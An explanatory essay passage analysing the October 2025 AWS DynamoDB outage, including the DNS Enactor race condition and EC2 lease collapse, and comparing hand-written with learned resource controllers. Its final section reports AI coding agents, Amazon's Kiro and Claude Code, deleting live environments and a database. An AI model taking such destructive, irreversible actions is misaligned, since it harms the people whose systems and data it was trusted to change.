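Engineers can read a hand-written rule like Borg's before it runs, but automation built on such rules can still fail. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lasted about 14 and a half hours. The Standard reported that it disrupted apps including Reddit, Roblox and Snapchat. It started in a system that uses hand-written rules to divide traffic between machines. The outage therefore helps to separate the risks of any automatic controller from those that learning adds.

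### How DynamoDB divides its traffic

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is the company's own account of the outage. DynamoDB is a database service that many customers and other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which pass requests on to servers. DNS returns the address of one load balancer, chosen at random according to weights. If two load balancers have weights of 3 and 1, DNS returns the first one's address for about three-quarters of new lookups.

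A component called the DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing them and their weights. Another component, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan. Together they carry out the loop that Kephart and Chess described, from monitoring to execution. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that plans still take effect if one group fails.

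Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, explains how the Enactors take turns. Before updating an address, an Enactor must hold a lock, a small record naming the Enactor that is currently making changes. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but Howard's team keeps them in DNS itself because this system has to work when DynamoDB is down.

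### The race between two Enactors

An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. It then applies the plan to each of DynamoDB's addresses in turn, waiting and retrying if another Enactor holds the lock for one of them. This is normally quick, but on 19 October one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind. In the table, Enactor A is the delayed one and the plan numbers are illustrative.

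| Step | Event | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, then has to wait for locks | 109 |
| 2 | The Planner writes many more plans, and B applies plan 145 to every address | 145 |
| 3 | B starts to delete plans far older than 145, while A gets the lock and applies plan 110 | 110 |
| 4 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110 | None |

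Each step was reasonable given the information the Enactor had. A's check was out of date by the time A acted on it, and B's clean-up did not allow for such an old plan being reinstalled. The designers had expected that an Enactor might briefly install a slightly older plan, but not one this old. A second check when A wrote the plan would have prevented this. SOL's expiry times on predictions guard against the same kind of fault.

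The result was an empty address record. Programs that looked up DynamoDB received a successful reply containing no addresses, so they could not connect.

### Why the automation could not repair itself

The next plan should have fixed the problem quickly. But whenever an Enactor installs a plan, it also updates a rollback record, which points to the previous plan so that engineers can return to it. Both changes must succeed or neither takes effect. With no plan in force, the code had nothing to put in the rollback record, so the whole update failed. All three Enactors ran the same code, so the other two could not install a plan either.

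People therefore had to repair the record by hand, and many of their tools relied on a working Enactor. Howard's team received hundreds of alarms, including one that pointed directly to the cause but was missed among the others. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes more, until their computers discarded the stored empty reply.

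### From a missing address to failed launches

Other systems took much longer to recover. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, has a manager that holds a time-limited lease on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB. As the leases expired, virtual machines already running continued normally, but EC2 could not launch new ones on servers without a lease. Google had compiled its forecasting model into Borg to avoid this kind of dependency.

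When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. The work took so long that attempts expired before they finished, and the manager queued them again. Suppose it can process 1,000 attempts a minute, each expires after five minutes, and 20,000 are waiting. The first 5,000 succeed. The other 15,000 have expired by the time the manager reaches them, and each goes to the back of a queue that is now 15 minutes long. From then on, no attempt succeeds, although the manager works at full speed. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it.

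| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty, and EC2's leases start to expire |
| 2:25 a.m., 20 October | Engineers restore the addresses, and the lease manager becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the lease manager's machines, which clears the queues |
| 5:28 a.m. | Every server has a lease again, and some launches succeed |
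| 6:21 a.m. | A backlog delays network settings, so some new virtual machines cannot communicate |
| 10:36 a.m. | The backlog clears |
| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers finish removing the limits on launches |

DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but launches of new virtual machines were impaired for 14 hours. The delay in network settings also affected the load-balancing service that AWS rents to customers. Its health checks tested new virtual machines before their network settings had arrived, and took healthy machines out of service when the tests failed. If the next test succeeded, the system returned them to service. This repeated switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic failover, which restored the healthy capacity.

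The last repairs were to Redshift, a service for analysing data. Redshift automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired, but EC2 could not supply replacements at the time, so some customers' clusters were unusable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

### What AWS changed

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide because the same race condition could have happened in any region. The existing weights stayed in place, and the service could run on them for several days. According to Howard, the team had fixed and validated the code by 22 October and restored the automation everywhere by 28 October.

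AWS also announced protections against incorrect DNS plans and a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. For EC2, it promised to test the lease manager's recovery and to limit new work based on the length of the queue. Most of these measures restrict how much an automatic system can change, or how much work it accepts, whatever its reason for acting, so they would be just as useful around a learned controller.

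### Faults that need no learning

The outage began with stale information, which also made the threshold autoscaler fail in the 2026 re-test. Readings can also be current but misleading. Park (2026), in *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, deliberately caused faults on rented virtual machines and calculated how simple threshold rules would have responded. With a target of 85% use, one rule would have allocated over 140% more capacity on one type of machine during a disk fault than without it. When the network was slow, the rule would have allocated about 17% less, because programs waiting for data use little processor time, and so would have removed capacity from a service already in trouble.

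Controllers can also conflict when none of them learns. In the October outage, besides the conflict between the two Enactors, health checks removed machines while another system was still connecting them. In August 2026 at Buildkite, a company that runs software builds, one application tried to add copies just after another had used up the available capacity, according to Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026). The cluster could request more servers, but they took time to arrive. Each autoscaler followed its own rule, and none compared the two applications' needs the way the arbiter in IBM's prototype did.

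Overload during recovery comes from queues and retries. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a test that paired DynamoDB with Lambda, an AWS service that starts a new copy of a program for each request. Lambda scaled up almost instantly, while DynamoDB adjusted more slowly and rejected requests, which Lambda sent again. DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to settle, and its cost rose by about 20% because it added too much capacity.

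A learned controller would face all of these faults too. It might handle some of them better, as IBM's networks did when they learned to stop moving servers back and forth. But it would need examples of them in its training data, and few logs include a region-wide recovery.

### What learning adds

Failures caused by unfamiliar inputs are the hardest to attribute. The October failure arose in a situation that the designers had not foreseen, and hand-written autoscalers have failed in similar ways. In August 2025, unexpected data and one bad line of code stopped Judoscale, a commercial autoscaling service, from adding capacity for most of its customers. McCrea (2025) reports in *Post-mortem* that the company did not notice for almost 12 hours.

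Systems with and without learning differ in how often this happens and how people repair it. Judoscale's engineers had to correct a line of code. A neural network returns an allocation for any input, however unlike its training data, and it can become less accurate because customers change their behaviour, even if the code has no errors. In AWARE's tests, the plain learner needed days of retraining after moving to a different program. *Machine learning-based cloud resource allocation algorithms* (2025), a review, considers this a field-wide weakness and suggests that the basic methods may need replacing. That suggestion goes further than the evidence, since Google keeps its lifetime forecasts accurate by retraining about once a month.

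A learner that trains on a live service explores by trying actions to find out what will happen, and the tests behind AWARE showed how much harm this can do early on. No Enactor in the October outage applied a plan for that purpose. The risk from exploration depends on the training method, however, and Autopilot avoids it.

Opaque decisions make failures harder to explain. After the outage, Howard's team reconstructed the sequence of events from logs in three systems. With an AI assistant's help, the engineers wrote a mathematical model of the locking method in TLA+, a language for checking every state a system can reach. Using the model, they found that the original design was correct but the code had diverged from it over the years. They fixed the differences and checked the new code against the model. A neural network has no such design to compare it with, and the tools that verify networks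 directly handle only small ones.

But readable code did not prevent the outage. The defect had gone unnoticed, and Howard thought ordinary tests might run a million times without producing the timing needed to trigger it. The system also labelled its DNS records with random identifiers, which slowed down tired engineers in the middle of the night. The code's readability helped most after the failure, when the team had to find the cause and show that the repair worked.

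### The public record on learned controllers

No public incident report attributes a production outage to a learned allocation controller. The closest documented cases are minor. A bug made Borg call its forecasting model incorrectly, and staff sometimes removed the learned controller from the chiller trials. Neither account reports harm to customers.

One reason for the empty record is that few such controllers are in production. For scaling in production, Khilji and colleagues list only rules with some machine learning added, such as Autopilot. They report that load balancing and service placement still run on rules, and they find only simulation evidence for resource allocation. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) mapped 1,794 studies of reliability and scaling. Of the 1,003 whose abstracts described how the researchers tested their system, 15.8% used production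 data or a production deployment. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the studies from their abstracts, and it covers all kinds of system, including many with no learning.

Companies also publish little about smaller failures. AWS promises a public summary only after events with broad and significant customer impact, and a learner that gave one service too few copies for an afternoon would not meet that threshold. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood (2021), who led machine-learning reliability at Google, described a real machine-learning outage to other reliability engineers but changed the details to keep those involved anonymous. The outage did not involve an allocation controller, but his account shows how such stories reach the public.

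The absence of reported failures is therefore weak evidence that learned controllers are safe. The October outage also does not show that hand-written automation is more dangerous, because hand-written automation controls far more of the world's computing. A fair comparison would need the number of failures per hour of control for each type, which no operator publishes.

### The December 2025 interruption

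A smaller AWS interruption did involve machine learning, though in a coding agent rather than an allocation controller. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a live system in mid-December 2025. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard, the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder relays the newspaper's further claim that employees had confirmed a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer.

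Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief and blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, a problem it says could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It calls the claim of a second event "entirely false".

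The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action that access controls should have stopped. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes a similar case outside Amazon, in which a setup mistake led the coding agent Claude Code to erase the live system of engineer Alexey Grigorev's website. Grigorev blamed his own decision to let the agent carry out changes from start to finish without safety checks. Permissions limit a coding agent much as Borg's filter limits its scoring rule, by removing some actions from the choice. After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.
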